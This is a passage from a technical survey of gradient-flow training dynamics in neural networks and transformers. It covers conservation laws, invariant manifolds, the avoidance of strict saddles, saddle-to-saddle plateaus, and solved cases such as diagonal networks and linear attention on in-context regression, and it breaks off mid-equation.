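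Layer normalisation is the main missing component. Tran and colleagues' method extends each layer's function to complex numbers and compares the points where the function becomes infinite. It cannot handle the singularities produced by the square roots in normalisation layers and the nested exponentials of stacked attention layers. Nguyen and Montúfar prove a complete list for some deep networks, but those networks use powers of the input as activations, which transformers do not.

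### More symmetries than laws

In physics, Noether's theorem assigns a conserved quantity to each continuous symmetry of a system. Nguyen and Montúfar show that some symmetries of gradient flow have no corresponding conserved quantity, although every conserved quantity gives a symmetry.

Their example is a two-layer linear network with output UVᵀx, where U and V are 2 × 2 matrices. Replacing U by US and V by V(S⁻¹)ᵀ, for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix S, leaves the output unchanged. S has four entries, so there are four independent symmetries. Two scale a column of U and inversely scale the same column of V, another mixes the columns symmetrically, and the last rotates the columns of both matrices. But the flow conserves only three independent quantities for any data, because they all come from UᵀU − VᵀV, a symmetric 2 × 2 matrix with three independent entries.

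The rotation is the symmetry that has no conservation law. If h is conserved for any data, ∇h is perpendicular to every loss gradient, so moving the weights along ∇h never changes the loss. Every conservation law therefore gives a symmetry, but a symmetry gives a conservation law only if its direction is the gradient of some function. A rotation moves the weights around a circle, and no function has a gradient that always points along the circle, because such a function would increase all the way around and yet have to return to its starting value.

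The network has eight weights, and at a typical point the possible loss gradients span four directions. The four directions perpendicular to them are the symmetries. Lie brackets add a fifth reachable direction, so three conservation laws remain. By the general theorem, the number of symmetries exceeds the number of laws by the number of directions that Lie brackets add. For a head of dimension r without rotary encodings, the key-query product has r² symmetries and r(r + 1)/2 laws, a gap of r(r − 1)/2, or 2,016 when r = 64.

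### What the laws fix about the final weights

Because of the gap, the laws usually do not determine the endpoint of the flow, even when the final function is known. Nguyen and Montúfar work this out for the network UVᵀ when the target is a multiple α of the identity matrix. If the starting value of UᵀU − VᵀV is H and the flow converges to a perfect fit, then

UᵀU = ½(H + √(H² + 4α²I))

This is the matrix version of the formula for u² in the two-weight model. It fixes the singular values of U and V, and hence how unevenly each matrix stretches vectors in different directions. For example, if α = 1 and H is diagonal with entries 9 and 0, then U ends with singular values of about 3.02 and 1, and V with 0.33 and 1. The starting weights and the data determine the remaining rotation or reflection, which no conservation law fixes.

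The laws do not restrict the function, because every full-rank key-query product remains possible whatever the start. For any such product and any value of the conserved matrix H, we can pair each singular value σ of the product with an eigenvalue h of H and solve uv = σ and u² − v² = h, as in the two-weight model. Using the solutions u and v as the singular values of Q and K gives weight matrices with exactly that product and that H. The laws restrict only which factorisation of the product the flow reaches.

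They can still influence the choice of function indirectly. Along the flow the product changes at the rate

d(QKᵀ)/dt = −(GKKᵀ + QQᵀG)

so the sizes of Q and K affect how fast it moves in each direction. If several functions fit the data, an unbalanced start and a balanced one may lead to different ones. Which one the flow reaches depends on the data, and a law that holds for all data cannot predict it. Marcotte and colleagues accordingly called conservation laws a "weak" form of implicit bias in 2023.

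### Structural invariant manifolds

Level sets of conserved quantities, like the hyperbola u² − v² = 9, are one kind of invariant manifold, but there are others. Zhao and colleagues define a structural invariant manifold as a smooth set of weights that the flow never leaves, whatever the data and the loss. The definition excludes sets that are invariant only for particular data, such as Musat and colleagues' manifolds, which come from symmetries of the training task.

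Their example is a network with two neurons, four weights and a one-dimensional input x:

F(x) = a₁e^(w₁x) + a₂e^(w₂x)

The two-dimensional plane a₁ = a₂, w₁ = w₂ is invariant because swapping the two neurons does not change F. On this plane, the network computes the same functions as a network with a single neuron. Zhao and colleagues prove that the only structural invariant manifolds of this model are the plane, everything outside the plane, and the whole space. The model therefore has a non-trivial invariant manifold but no conserved quantities except constants, since the level sets of any other conserved quantity would be further invariant sets.

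Their general theorem uses the same idea of switching data sets. The orbit of a point is the set of points reachable from it by following flows for different data, forwards or backwards. A set is invariant for all data and losses exactly when it is a union of orbits. Models that are linear in their weights, with independent terms, have a single orbit, so they have no non-trivial structural invariant manifold. In fully connected networks, such manifolds arise when neurons are identical or, if the activation is zero at zero, when all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero. Zhao and colleagues note that these symmetries extend to transformers.

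In an attention layer, two heads with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical. A head with V = O = 0 adds nothing to the output. The gradient of V is proportional to O and the gradient of O is proportional to V, so both matrices stay at zero, and Q and K receive no gradient.

As with the line u = v, a random start almost never lies on a lower-dimensional invariant set. A path that starts outside the set can approach it but never enter it, because running the equation backwards from any point in the set stays in the set. Zhao and colleagues point out that starting close to the set also matters, since the network then behaves approximately like the smaller one for a while. Nearby paths separate at most exponentially, so starting ten times closer adds a fixed amount to the time for which this approximation is guaranteed.

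The manifold is invariant for any data, but whether it is attractive depends on the data. For attention heads, the conservation laws limit how close the flow can come to it. Two heads with random weights start with different values of QᵀQ − KᵀK. These values never change, so under gradient flow the heads cannot converge to identical weights, although they may come to compute the same function. Similarly, V and O cannot both go to zero if VᵀV − OᵀO starts at a nonzero value. A smaller initialisation scale makes these differences smaller and lets the flow come closer to the manifold. GELU neurons have no such laws preventing them from converging to identical weights.

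### Attraction by gradient noise

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin et al., 2023) explains how minibatch gradient noise can make an invariant manifold attractive where the flow would move away from it. On a manifold that comes from a symmetry of the network, the gradient of every training example points along the manifold, so the noise cannot push the weights off it. Close to the manifold, the noise in the perpendicular direction is proportional to the distance from it. The noise therefore multiplies this distance by random factors, which usually shrinks it.

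For example, suppose that both weights in the two-weight model, u and v, equal a small number s, and that the target is 6 or −4 with equal probability, so its average is 1. With η = 0.1, full-batch gradient descent uses the average target and multiplies s by about 1.1 at each step, so it moves away from the origin. SGD with batch size one multiplies s by about 1.6 when the target is 6 and by about 0.6 when it is −4. One step of each kind multiplies s by about 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, so a typical run shrinks towards the saddle at the origin, where the output is 0 instead of 1.

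Chen and colleagues turn this into a condition for one perpendicular direction. Let λ be the curvature of the loss in that direction, and let the noise have variance νθ² per unit of flow time at distance θ from the manifold. In the stochastic differential equation for SGD, the logarithm of the distance drifts at the rate −λ − ν/2, so the manifold is attractive if

λ + ν/2 > 0

Noise can make a saddle or even a local maximum attract the weights, whereas attraction without noise requires positive curvature. Since ν is proportional to the step size divided by the batch size, this effect disappears in the gradient flow limit.

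Chen and colleagues found that some neurons in trained deep networks had vanished or become redundant. They suggest that this collapse to simpler networks helps explain why training with a large learning rate for a long initial period improves performance on new data.

The one-dimensional condition does not carry over directly to many dimensions. With k directions perpendicular to the manifold, only one component of a random push points towards or away from it, and the others are sideways and increase the distance. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) finds that noise of equal strength in all directions can trap the weights by itself only if k is small. Otherwise the average gradient or weight decay must pull them inwards too. Two attention heads can differ in thousands of directions, so noise alone would make them identical only if it were very unequal across directions.

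There is some evidence from small transformers that the task affects which symmetry class a network reaches, meaning which of its neurons become nearly identical. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) trained two-layer networks and simple transformers on several synthetic tasks, using the same starting weights for each task. The distances between the final weights of six neurons showed different symmetry classes for different tasks. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) connects invariant subspaces with chaotic attractors and weakened stability, and so with limits on predicting the result of a training run.

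### Curved and flat invariants under finite steps

Gradient descent replaces Q by Q − ηGK and K by K − ηGᵀQ. Multiplying out, the terms of order η cancel as they did for the flow, and one step changes the conserved matrix by

η²(KᵀGᵀGK − QᵀGGᵀQ)

In the two-weight model, each step multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². The violation occurs because each step follows a straight line tangent to the level set, while the level set curves away from that line.

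The cancellation works for every G, including the one from a minibatch, so noise adds no error of order η. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the average squared gradient stays bounded, the expected drift of a conserved quantity under SGD is at most a constant times the sum of the squared step sizes. With a fixed step, this sum is η² times the number of steps, or η times the flow time, so halving the step halves the bound at equal flow time. If the step shrinks in proportion to 1/k, where k is the step number, the expected drift stays bounded however long the run.

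Full-batch gradient descent that starts on an invariant linear subspace stays there exactly, because each step is a straight line within the subspace. This holds at any step size, even one so large that the loss oscillates. Chen and colleagues prove the same for SGD at any batch size when the subspace comes from a symmetry of the network. Gradient descent also preserves the law for the softmax classification layer exactly, up to rounding errors, because the conserved quantity is a sum of weights and its level sets are therefore flat.

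### Tests in trained networks

Marcotte and colleagues measured the drift of the conserved quantity in a ResNet-18, an image classifier, over 50 steps of SGD at several learning rates η between 0.001 and 0.005, with ten random starts for each. The drift was proportional to η², as the bound predicts. The drift was also proportional to η² for the query and key weights of the first attention head in a transformer they trained to classify film reviews.

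Tran and colleagues extended the test to vision transformers and to language models with the Qwen-3 architecture. They used full-batch gradient descent on small data sets and SGD on large ones. The drift again grew in line with η² times the number of steps for attention with and without rotary encodings, for SwiGLU layers and for the gates of mixture-of-experts models.

Nguyen and Montúfar followed the laws for longer in nanoGPT, a small character-level language model. Their version had six layers with six heads each, and two of the layers used grouped-query attention. They trained it on Shakespeare's plays with plain SGD for 20,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, for a flow time of 200. They used no weight decay, dropout or gradient clipping, because these could interfere with the laws. As a control, they tracked the sums QᵀQ + KᵀK and VᵀV + OᵀO, which the flow does not conserve. They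 divided every change by the initial size of the matrices involved.

The model learned to write recognisable words in the form of a play. For the query and key weights, the conserved differences drifted much less than the sums. The same was true of the value and output weights in most layers, but only for the first 5,000 steps in layers 1 and 2. Small steps therefore do not guarantee approximate conservation over a long run. The control shows that the weights moved substantially while the differences stayed nearly constant, but not how small the drift must be for the flow to predict the final weights.

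Marcotte and colleagues prove that each conservation law without weight decay corresponds to a time-dependent law with weight decay. For attention, weight decay multiplies QᵀQ − KᵀK by e^(−2ζt), as it does u² − v² in the two-weight model. With ζ = 0.01, a run as long as the nanoGPT experiment would reduce the matrix to about 2 per cent of its starting value.

Adam has a more drastic effect on conserved quantities. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified full-batch version without running averages, whose small-step limit is the sign flow. They numerically computed the number of conserved quantities for a two-layer linear network and for an attention layer, and found none except when all dimensions equal one, where |u| − |v| is constant. Replacing Q and K with QS and K(S⁻¹)ᵀ still leaves the network's function unchanged, but the conservation law depends on a cancellation that fails when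 each gradient entry is replaced by its sign. Adam still preserves the subspace of identical heads, because two heads with the same weights and running averages receive the same update.

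## Theorems on fixed points and random starting weights

Conserved quantities limit which weights the flow can reach, and it can stop only at fixed points. Gradient descent has the same fixed points for any step size η, because its step −η∇L(θ) is zero exactly where the flow's velocity −∇L(θ) is zero.

Gradient descent can settle at fewer minima than the flow can, because the sharpness there must be below 2/η. Strict saddles repel both. In a direction of negative curvature λ, the flow multiplies a small displacement from the saddle by e^(−ηλ) over time η, and gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − ηλ in one step. Both factors exceed 1 for every η > 0.

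### Why random starts avoid strict saddles

A strict saddle repels in some directions and may attract in others, so some runs do end there. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, show how rare they are. One of their examples is the loss

L(x, y) = ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y²

The function f(x, y) = x²/2 − y²/2 + y⁴/4 has minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and a strict saddle at the origin. Each gradient descent step multiplies x by 1 − η and replaces y with (1 + η)y − ηy³. If y starts at exactly zero, it stays zero and the run converges to the saddle along the x-axis. From any other start, |y| grows near the saddle. Only starts on the x-axis therefore lead to the saddle, and a random draw from the plane has probability zero of landing there. In the two-weight model, the starts that lead to the saddle form the line u = −v.

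The general proof first considers runs near the saddle. If the network has n weights and the Hessian at the saddle has p negative eigenvalues, then by the stable manifold theorem every run that stays near the saddle forever lies on a smooth surface of dimension n − p. Since p is at least 1, this surface has zero volume, just as a curve in a plane has zero area.

Random starts are spread over the whole space, however, and not just near the saddle. If a run converges to the saddle, then after some number of steps k its weights lie on the surface. The starts to worry about are thus all those that k steps carry onto the surface, for any k. To show that they too have zero volume, Lee and colleagues undo the steps. Let M now be a bound on the curvature everywhere, and let η be below 1/M. If two points a and b landed on the same point, then

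a − b = η(∇L(a) − ∇L(b))

and the right-hand side is at most ηM times as long as a − b. Since ηM is below 1, a and b must be equal. Each step therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, and smooth maps send sets of zero volume to sets of zero volume. This gives one such set for each k, and together these countably many sets still have zero volume.

The gradient-flow version of the theorem needs no condition on the step size, because running the equation backwards in time reverses the flow. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) uses this version for a small network whose loss is not smooth everywhere. Its proof replaces the loss with a smooth one that is identical near the saddle, so a run that converges to the saddle eventually follows the flow of the smooth loss.

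The 2016 theorem covers at most countably many saddles. In a transformer, saddles usually come in continuous families, since rescaling the query and key weights moves a saddle without changing the network's function. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017), a follow-up, covers all strict saddles and extends the result to other methods, including block coordinate descent, which updates one block of weights at a time. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that SGD also avoids strict saddles, including whole sets of them, with probability one.

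None of this guarantees a good solution, because a run may end at a poor local minimum or fail to converge. Lee and colleagues show that, under their other conditions, a run whose weights stay bounded converges if the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Softmax, GELU and cross-entropy are all analytic. With cross-entropy, however, the weights can grow without bound, and then the run has no limit for the theorem to exclude.

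### Step sizes when the curvature has no bound

No step size η satisfies η < 1/M for attention, because no finite M bounds the curvature everywhere. Even in the two-weight model, the second derivative of the loss with respect to v is u², which has no upper limit, and attention scores depend on products of weights in the same way.

*Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) gives an example in which gradient descent with a large step reaches a strict saddle from many starting points. The loss has a strict saddle at the origin and equals ½‖x‖² plus a constant wherever ‖x‖ is above 2. The gradient there is x, so a step of size 1 sends every such x directly to the saddle. This happens only when the step size is exactly 1. With a step size of 0.99, gradient descent sends x to 0.01x, so different starts lead to different points, from almost all of which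 it moves away from the saddle. The paper accordingly proves that gradient descent with a line search, which starts from a maximum step and shortens it until the loss falls enough, avoids strict saddles for almost every choice of that maximum and almost every start.

For fixed steps, *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) raised the step-size limit from 1/M to 2/M, provided that the points where a step is not locally invertible have zero volume and include no saddles. That result still requires a finite M, but *Non-Singularity of the Gradient Descent Map for Neural Networks* (2025) does not. It covers networks with fully connected, convolutional or softmax attention layers and activations made of analytic pieces, such as the sigmoid and ReLU. It proves that, for almost every step size, the set of points that one step maps into a set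 of zero volume also has zero volume. The backwards part of the argument relies on this property, so saddle avoidance no longer depends on small steps for these networks.

### Two meanings of "generic"

In the theorems above, a statement holds generically if it fails with probability zero. The theorems apply regardless of the initialisation scale, because if the starting weights come from a distribution with a density, so do the same weights multiplied by 0.001.

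"Generic" can also mean typical of starts of a certain size. For example, gradient flow on the two-weight loss ends near a balanced minimum from most small starts, but not from most large ones. Theorems about small starts usually combine the two meanings. In them, training starts at αθ₀, where the random vector θ₀ sets the direction, and α goes to zero. The conclusion holds for almost every direction, but how small α must be can depend on the direction. The staged-learning theorems below give no value of α to compare with the initialisation of a real network.

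A guarantee that holds with probability one also doesn't limit how long a run takes. Runs that start close to the surface leading into a saddle have positive probability, and they leave the saddle late. For example, with Gaussian starting weights and a single direction of downward curvature, the magnitude of the component along that direction is below one per cent of its standard deviation in about 0.8 per cent of runs.

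### How long a run stays near a saddle

Let μ be the absolute value of the negative eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the downward curvature. A displacement of size ε along the corresponding eigenvector grows as εe^(μt) under the flow and reaches size 1 at time log(1/ε)/μ. During this time the gradient is small, so the loss curve has a plateau.

At the origin of the two-weight model, μ = 1. The flow takes a time of 6.9, or 69 steps of size 0.1, to grow a displacement of ε = 0.001 to 1. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies the displacement by 1.1 per step and needs 72.5 steps. The corrected flow of Barrett and Dherin, which penalizes large gradients, predicts 72.7. Gradient descent lags because it uses the slope at the start of each step, while the flow speeds up during the step. The lag is about ημ/2 of the waiting time, or five per cent here. It is harmless on the plateau but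 conspicuous at the end. At step 69, this linear approximation puts the flow at 0.99 and gradient descent at only 0.72, although both move along the same line. Two runs compared at equal flow time can therefore look far apart during a sudden drop in the loss when one is only a few steps behind.

Escape takes much longer if the saddle is flat. For example, all second derivatives of the three-weight loss ½(uvw − 1)² vanish at the origin, so the saddle there is not strict. If the three weights all start at ε, their common value a obeys da/dt ≈ a² near the origin. Under this approximation, a takes time 1/ε − 1 to grow from ε to 1.

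| Starting size ε | Two weights, flow | Two weights, gradient descent | Three weights, flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 90 |
| 0.001 | 69.1 | 72.5 | 9,990 |
| 0.000001 | 138.2 | 145.0 | about 10 million |

The table counts steps of size 0.1, or the same flow time, and keeps only the leading term of the growth.

The theorem on strict saddles does not cover non-strict (flat) ones, so for shallow ReLU networks, *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points* (2022) concludes only that, with probability one, limit points are local minima or non-strict saddles. *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up* (2025) proves avoidance for a class of flat saddles under a technical assumption called tameness, and conjectures that the assumption is unnecessary. According to the paper, a proof of the conjecture should settle many cases of gradient flow in linear networks.

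Conservation laws are sometimes enough to show that random starting weights have zero probability of converging to a particular fixed point. In the three-weight model, the flow preserves u² − v² and v² − w². Both are zero at the origin, so only starting weights with |u| = |v| = |w| can converge to it, and these have probability zero.

### One transition, followed through its linearisation

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, analyse how a one-layer, single-head transformer leaves one saddle after another under gradient flow. Their training sequences come from a Markov chain in which the current token repeats with probability p, and otherwise the next token is drawn from a fixed distribution π. Under π, one token is frequent and the others are equally rare. Training adjusts the embeddings E (one row per token), the output weights U, and the query and key weights Q and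 K. All of these start with random entries of size ε, so training begins close to the fixed point at the origin.

Keeping only the leading terms near the origin gives

dE/dt = AUᵀ, dU/dt = EᵀA, with A = π(π − 1/d)ᵀ

where d is the number of tokens and π − 1/d lists how far each token's frequency lies above or below the average. The matrix A has rank one, so a single pattern grows, at the rate ‖π‖‖π − 1/d‖. All rows of E turn towards one common direction a, and their lengths become proportional to the tokens' frequencies. The data determine those proportions, and the random start determines a. In one of the experiments, π was (0.75, 0.19, 0.05, 0.01), for which the rate is about 0.46. A start at ε = 0.001 would then take about 15 units of flow time to leave the origin. Q and K hardly move in this phase, because their gradients vanish to leading order.

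The run then approaches a second fixed point, at which E and U have grown along a while Q and K are still zero. Here the model predicts the overall frequencies π whatever the input. The linearised equations split into two blocks. The block for E and U has no growing direction, and the block for attention is

dQ/dt = c aaᵀK, dK/dt = c aaᵀQ

The constant c is positive and proportional to p. If tokens never repeated, knowing the current token would be useless and this instability would disappear. Along the direction a, the sum of Q and K grows as e^(ct) and their difference decays as e^(−ct), so the two matrices become aligned.

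Chen, Lin and colleagues bound the error of this linearisation by a constant times ε²e^(2μt). The displacement is about εe^(μt), so the relative error is at most of order εe^(μt), which stays small until the displacement approaches size 1. The linear equations therefore describe almost the whole plateau, and the smaller the initial displacement, the better they predict the direction in which the run leaves it.

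That direction makes the attention scores proportional to ππᵀ, so every token attends mainly to the frequent one, which is the "focus" of the title. Once attention is strong, the analysis moves from the full linearisation to an invariant manifold on which every weight matrix has rank one. On this manifold, the embeddings of the frequent token and of the rare tokens move in opposite directions, and the focus weakens again ("dilution"). Training then stalls near a fixed point where the linearisation has no growing direction, because equally rare tokens are interchangeable. In a three-token example, a small difference δ between the two rare frequencies creates a growing direction with a strength proportional to δ. The model can then begin to distinguish the rare tokens, although this should take a long time when their frequencies differ only slightly.

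These theorems describe the neighbourhood of each fixed point in the limit of small ε. The movement of training from one fixed point to the next was observed in experiments, not proved. In the synthetic experiments, all tokens' attention to the most frequent token rose between steps 350 and 550, and then the other tokens' attention to it partly fell. The cycle repeated for the remaining tokens in turn. The same simplified architecture behaved similarly on text from WikiText and TinyStories. The analysis covers the order of events within a cycle but not the final weights, and it leaves out layer normalisation, multiple heads and multiple layers.

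### Why the next stop is often another saddle

In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training lingers near one saddle after another. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) traces this behavior to fixed points of smaller networks that are also present in larger ones. If a small network with a few attention heads is at a fixed point, we can add a new head with the same query and key weights as an existing head, and split the existing head's value weights between the two. The output stays the same and every gradient is still zero, so the larger network has a fixed point at which it computes the smaller network's solution. Under mild conditions, this point is a saddle.

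The structural invariant manifolds, such as the one on which two heads are identical, connect these fixed points. A run that leaves a saddle close to such a manifold can follow the manifold to the best solution available with one more head, which may again be a saddle of the full network. This requires one head or one direction to grow much faster than the rest, which can happen in two ways in the two-layer models that Zhang, Saxe and Latham analyse.

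In linear networks, the weights grow along each singular direction of the input-output correlation at a rate equal to that direction's singular value. By the time the leading component, with singular value s₁, has grown from ε to 1, the next, with singular value s₂, has reached only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). If s₂ is half of s₁, starting at ε = 0.001 leaves the second component at about 0.03, so the network is close to rank one. Starting at ε = 0.1 leaves it at about 0.32, so the two directions are barely separated.

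In linear attention, which omits the softmax, the random start causes heads to grow at different times. A head's growth rate increases with its size, as in the equation dv/dt = v². If two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001, the larger one reaches infinity at time 500, when the smaller one has only reached 0.002. With more heads, the largest starting values lie closer together, and plateaus become shorter. Adding neurons to a linear network has little effect on plateau length.

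Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove these separations for simplified equations that hold near the origin and give heuristic arguments for the later stages. In their simulations, plateaus shrink gradually as the initialisation scale increases. Large random initial weights are far from the invariant manifolds of small networks, and training from them generally shows no saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

### Diagonal networks, where theorems reach the endpoint

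A diagonal linear network predicts Σ kᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient kᵢ is the product of two or more weights of its own. With two weights per coefficient, the network is many copies of the two-weight model with one shared loss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, determine the full course of the network's training from initial weights sθ₀ in the limit as s goes to zero.

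At first every coefficient is close to zero. Coefficient i becomes active after a waiting time proportional to its distance divided by its speed. Its speed is the size of the correlation between feature i and the remaining error, and its distance depends on the starting weights and the number of factors. The coefficient with the shortest wait activates first. All active coefficients then quickly minimise the loss together, subject to keeping their signs. This changes the remaining error, and so the speeds of all the other coefficients, which keep the progress they have already made. The process repeats until the model fits the data perfectly. The theorem assumes that such a fit exists and that a single coefficient has the shortest wait at each stage.

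The coefficients keep their signs because the conservation laws confine the weights behind each one to a curve. For a coefficient to change sign, its weights would have to shrink back along this curve to their starting size, which would take far longer than the rest of the learning phase.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues prove that the final coefficients minimise

Σ (tᵢ⁺kᵢ⁺ + tᵢ⁻kᵢ⁻)

among all perfect fits. Here kᵢ⁺ and kᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of kᵢ, and tᵢ⁺ and tᵢ⁻ are the distances for growing in each direction. With two factors all the distances are equal, so the sum is the ordinary ℓ₁ norm, which favours solutions with few nonzero coefficients. With three or more factors, the distances depend on the direction of the starting weights, however small those weights are. In a numerical example with four features, the ordinary norm selects the third and fourth. Halving the penalty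 on the first coefficient changes the choice to the first and fourth. A vanishing initialisation scale therefore does not always make the flow forget its start.

The waiting times grow as log(1/s) for two factors and as 1/s for three, as in the table above. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested the theory by running gradient descent in high-precision arithmetic, with a step of 0.1 and starts of size 10⁻⁶⁰. The plateaus matched the predicted coefficients. One coefficient changed sign during the run. Under the flow, it would first have had to shrink back to its initial size of about 10⁻¹²⁰, but it did not, because finite steps slightly violate the conservation laws and even a tiny violation is visible at such scales. Whether the results extend to realistic starts, to gradient descent or to Adam remains open.

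### Gradual rank increase in transformers

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues, 2023) extends this reasoning to transformers of any depth by making all attention matrices diagonal and training only those. The output then depends on the products of corresponding query and key entries, and of corresponding value and output entries. Each such pair (u, v) obeys the equations of the two-weight model with the error r replaced by −g, where g is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to uv. While g is nearly constant, u + v therefore grows as e^(gt). If the weights start at size α, the pair with the largest |g| at the origin becomes active first, after a time of about log(1/α)/|g|. It then converges within a time that does not depend on α, and the next plateau begins.

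The theorem describes training over times proportional to log(1/α) as α goes to zero. In each stage at most one product becomes active, so the rank of the key-query product or of the value-output product rises by at most one, in one head of one layer. Which product activates next depends on the loss and the data. The proof assumes that no two products tie to activate next, that the active weights converge to a strict local minimum given which products are active, and that small disturbances do not change this. Boix-Adserà and colleagues checked these assumptions numerically for a single attention head. The theorem describes the sequence of plateaus but gives no simple criterion, like the ℓ₁ norm above, for the final solution. It also excludes cases in which the weights grow forever, as they can with cross-entropy.

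Their experiments dropped the simplifications, training vision transformers on images and GPT-2 on text with Adam, cross-entropy and full weight matrices. Random starting matrices already have high rank at the default initialisation scale, so the researchers measured the learned change in each product rather than the product itself. The stable rank of this change (the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them) rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the starting matrix. Smaller initial weights led to lower ranks. These results support a gradual increase in rank under practical conditions, though the theorem requires tiny initial weights and gradient flow.

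### Linear attention with merged and separate keys and queries

Full matrices are tractable in linear attention. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, train one such layer on in-context linear regression. Each sequence contains N pairs (x, y) with y = wᵀx, for a hidden vector w that changes from sequence to sequence, followed by a new x for which the model must predict y. Let D be the dimension of x, Λ its covariance matrix, and β the average of yx over the pairs. With certain weights set to zero at the start, where they then remain, head i contributes

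vᵢβᵀUᵢx

if a single matrix Uᵢ replaces its key-query product, and vᵢ(βᵀkᵢ)(qᵢᵀx) if it has separate key and query vectors kᵢ and qᵢ.

In the merged version, the fixed points form two sets: the origin, which is unstable, and the manifold of global minima. From a small start the loss has one plateau and one abrupt drop. Any run that converges without ending at the origin reaches a global minimum, and all global minima compute the same function,

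βᵀ(Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N)⁻¹x

where tr(Λ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Λ. For long sequences this is nearly ordinary least-squares regression. The final function is thus fixed, while the final weights depend on the start.

With separate vectors, the number of fixed points grows exponentially with D. If fixed points that compute the same function are counted once, there are 2^D, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of Λ that the model may have learned. That is 16 for D = 4 and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for D = 64. A model with at least D heads can still represent every function that the merged version can, so the extra fixed points come entirely from the way the weights are arranged.

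Training from small initial weights visits only a few of these fixed points. In simulations with D = 4 and eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss fell in four drops, and at each drop another head's key vector aligned with a new eigenvector. On the plateau after m drops, the model approximately performs regression on the first m principal components, the directions in which x varies most. Zhang, Singh and colleagues prove the list of fixed points. For the path between them, they assume a particular form for the weights that reduces the equations to a few scalar ones, whose solutions match the simulations. At convergence, the model again approximately performs least-squares regression. Many theoretical studies of transformers merge the weights, which hides the order of learning.

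Escape from the origin is also slower with separate vectors, because three small factors multiply instead of two. With the eigenvalues above and in the same time units, a merged model starting at 0.001 escapes after about log(1000)/0.19, or 37. A head whose three factors all start at 0.001, already aligned with the leading eigenvector, takes about 1/(0.16 × 0.001), or 6,250. The origin is a flat saddle for separate vectors, but it still cannot be the endpoint from a random start, because the flow conserves the differences between v², ‖k‖² and ‖q‖² in each head.

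The order of learning also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies the flow that models Muon, an optimiser that equalises the singular values of each weight update. Under this flow, linear attention learns all its heads at the same time instead of one by one.

### Plateaus at shorter n-grams

The theorems on diagonal and linear attention cover training that starts near the origin, whereas *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies plateaus far from it. In its task, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, with probabilities that differ from sequence to sequence, so the model has to infer them from the text so far. A k-gram estimator finds earlier places where the last k − 1 tokens occurred and counts which tokens came next. For k = 2, an induction head does this, averaging over all earlier occurrences.

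An explicit choice of weights makes a simplified two-layer transformer compute the k-gram estimator for any k up to n. Each first-layer head fetches one of the preceding tokens, and the second layer looks for matching histories. Shortening the history requires turning off the heads that fetch the more distant tokens and deleting the corresponding parts of the second layer's query and key weights.

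The gradient is nearly zero at each of these points, even for k below n. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the average over sequences of the prediction error multiplied by the derivative of the log-probabilities with respect to the weights. At the k-gram weights, this derivative depends only on the sequence's transition probabilities and its last k − 1 tokens. Among sequences that share these, the k-gram prediction is correct on average, so the errors cancel. The model could predict better by using one more token of history, but that requires a head that fetches the token and a second layer that compares it. A small change to only one of them does not reduce the loss, just as changing only u does not reduce it at the origin of the two-weight model.

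The cancellation is exact only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights, so Varre and colleagues call these points near-stationary. Their bound on the gradient goes to zero as the scale c of the attention weights and the sequence length T grow in proportion.

The theorem involves no initialisation scale or training run, so it does not determine the order of learning or the final solution. Experiments with Adam provide evidence that training visits these points. With n = 3, five possible tokens and sequences of length 32, the two first-layer heads began by attending evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the immediately preceding token, as the 2-gram solution requires. One of them then switched to the token before that, and the model became a 3-gram estimator. In a similar run with n = 4, the plateaus in the test loss matched the losses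 of the 1-gram, 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram estimators. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature or gradient noise eventually moves training off each plateau, but they leave the analysis of this escape to future work.

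## Transformer models whose flow has been solved to the end

Saddle avoidance rules out some endpoints but does not identify the one a run reaches. For a few simplified transformers, theorists have identified that endpoint or, where the weights grow forever, the direction in which they grow.

### In-context regression with one linear attention layer

The most complete solution is for the in-context regression task of the previous section, in which a model sees N example pairs and must predict y = wᵀx for a new x, with a different w in each prompt. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) draw x from a Gaussian with covariance Λ and w from a standard Gaussian, and minimise the population loss, the average squared error over infinitely many prompts.

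The linear attention layer merges the value and output weights into one matrix and the key and query weights into another. For inputs of dimension d, the two matrices have 2(d + 1)² entries, but only (d + 1)² affect the prediction. 2d of those start at zero and stay there because w and −w are equally likely, so their gradients cancel on average. The remaining d² + 1 entries are a d × d block U of the key-query matrix and a single value weight v. For d = 20, that is 401 entries instead of 882.

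The model predicts vβᵀUx, where β is the average of yx over the pairs. With Γ = Λ + (Λ + tr(Λ)I)/N, the flow is

dU/dt = vΛ² − v²ΓΛUΛ

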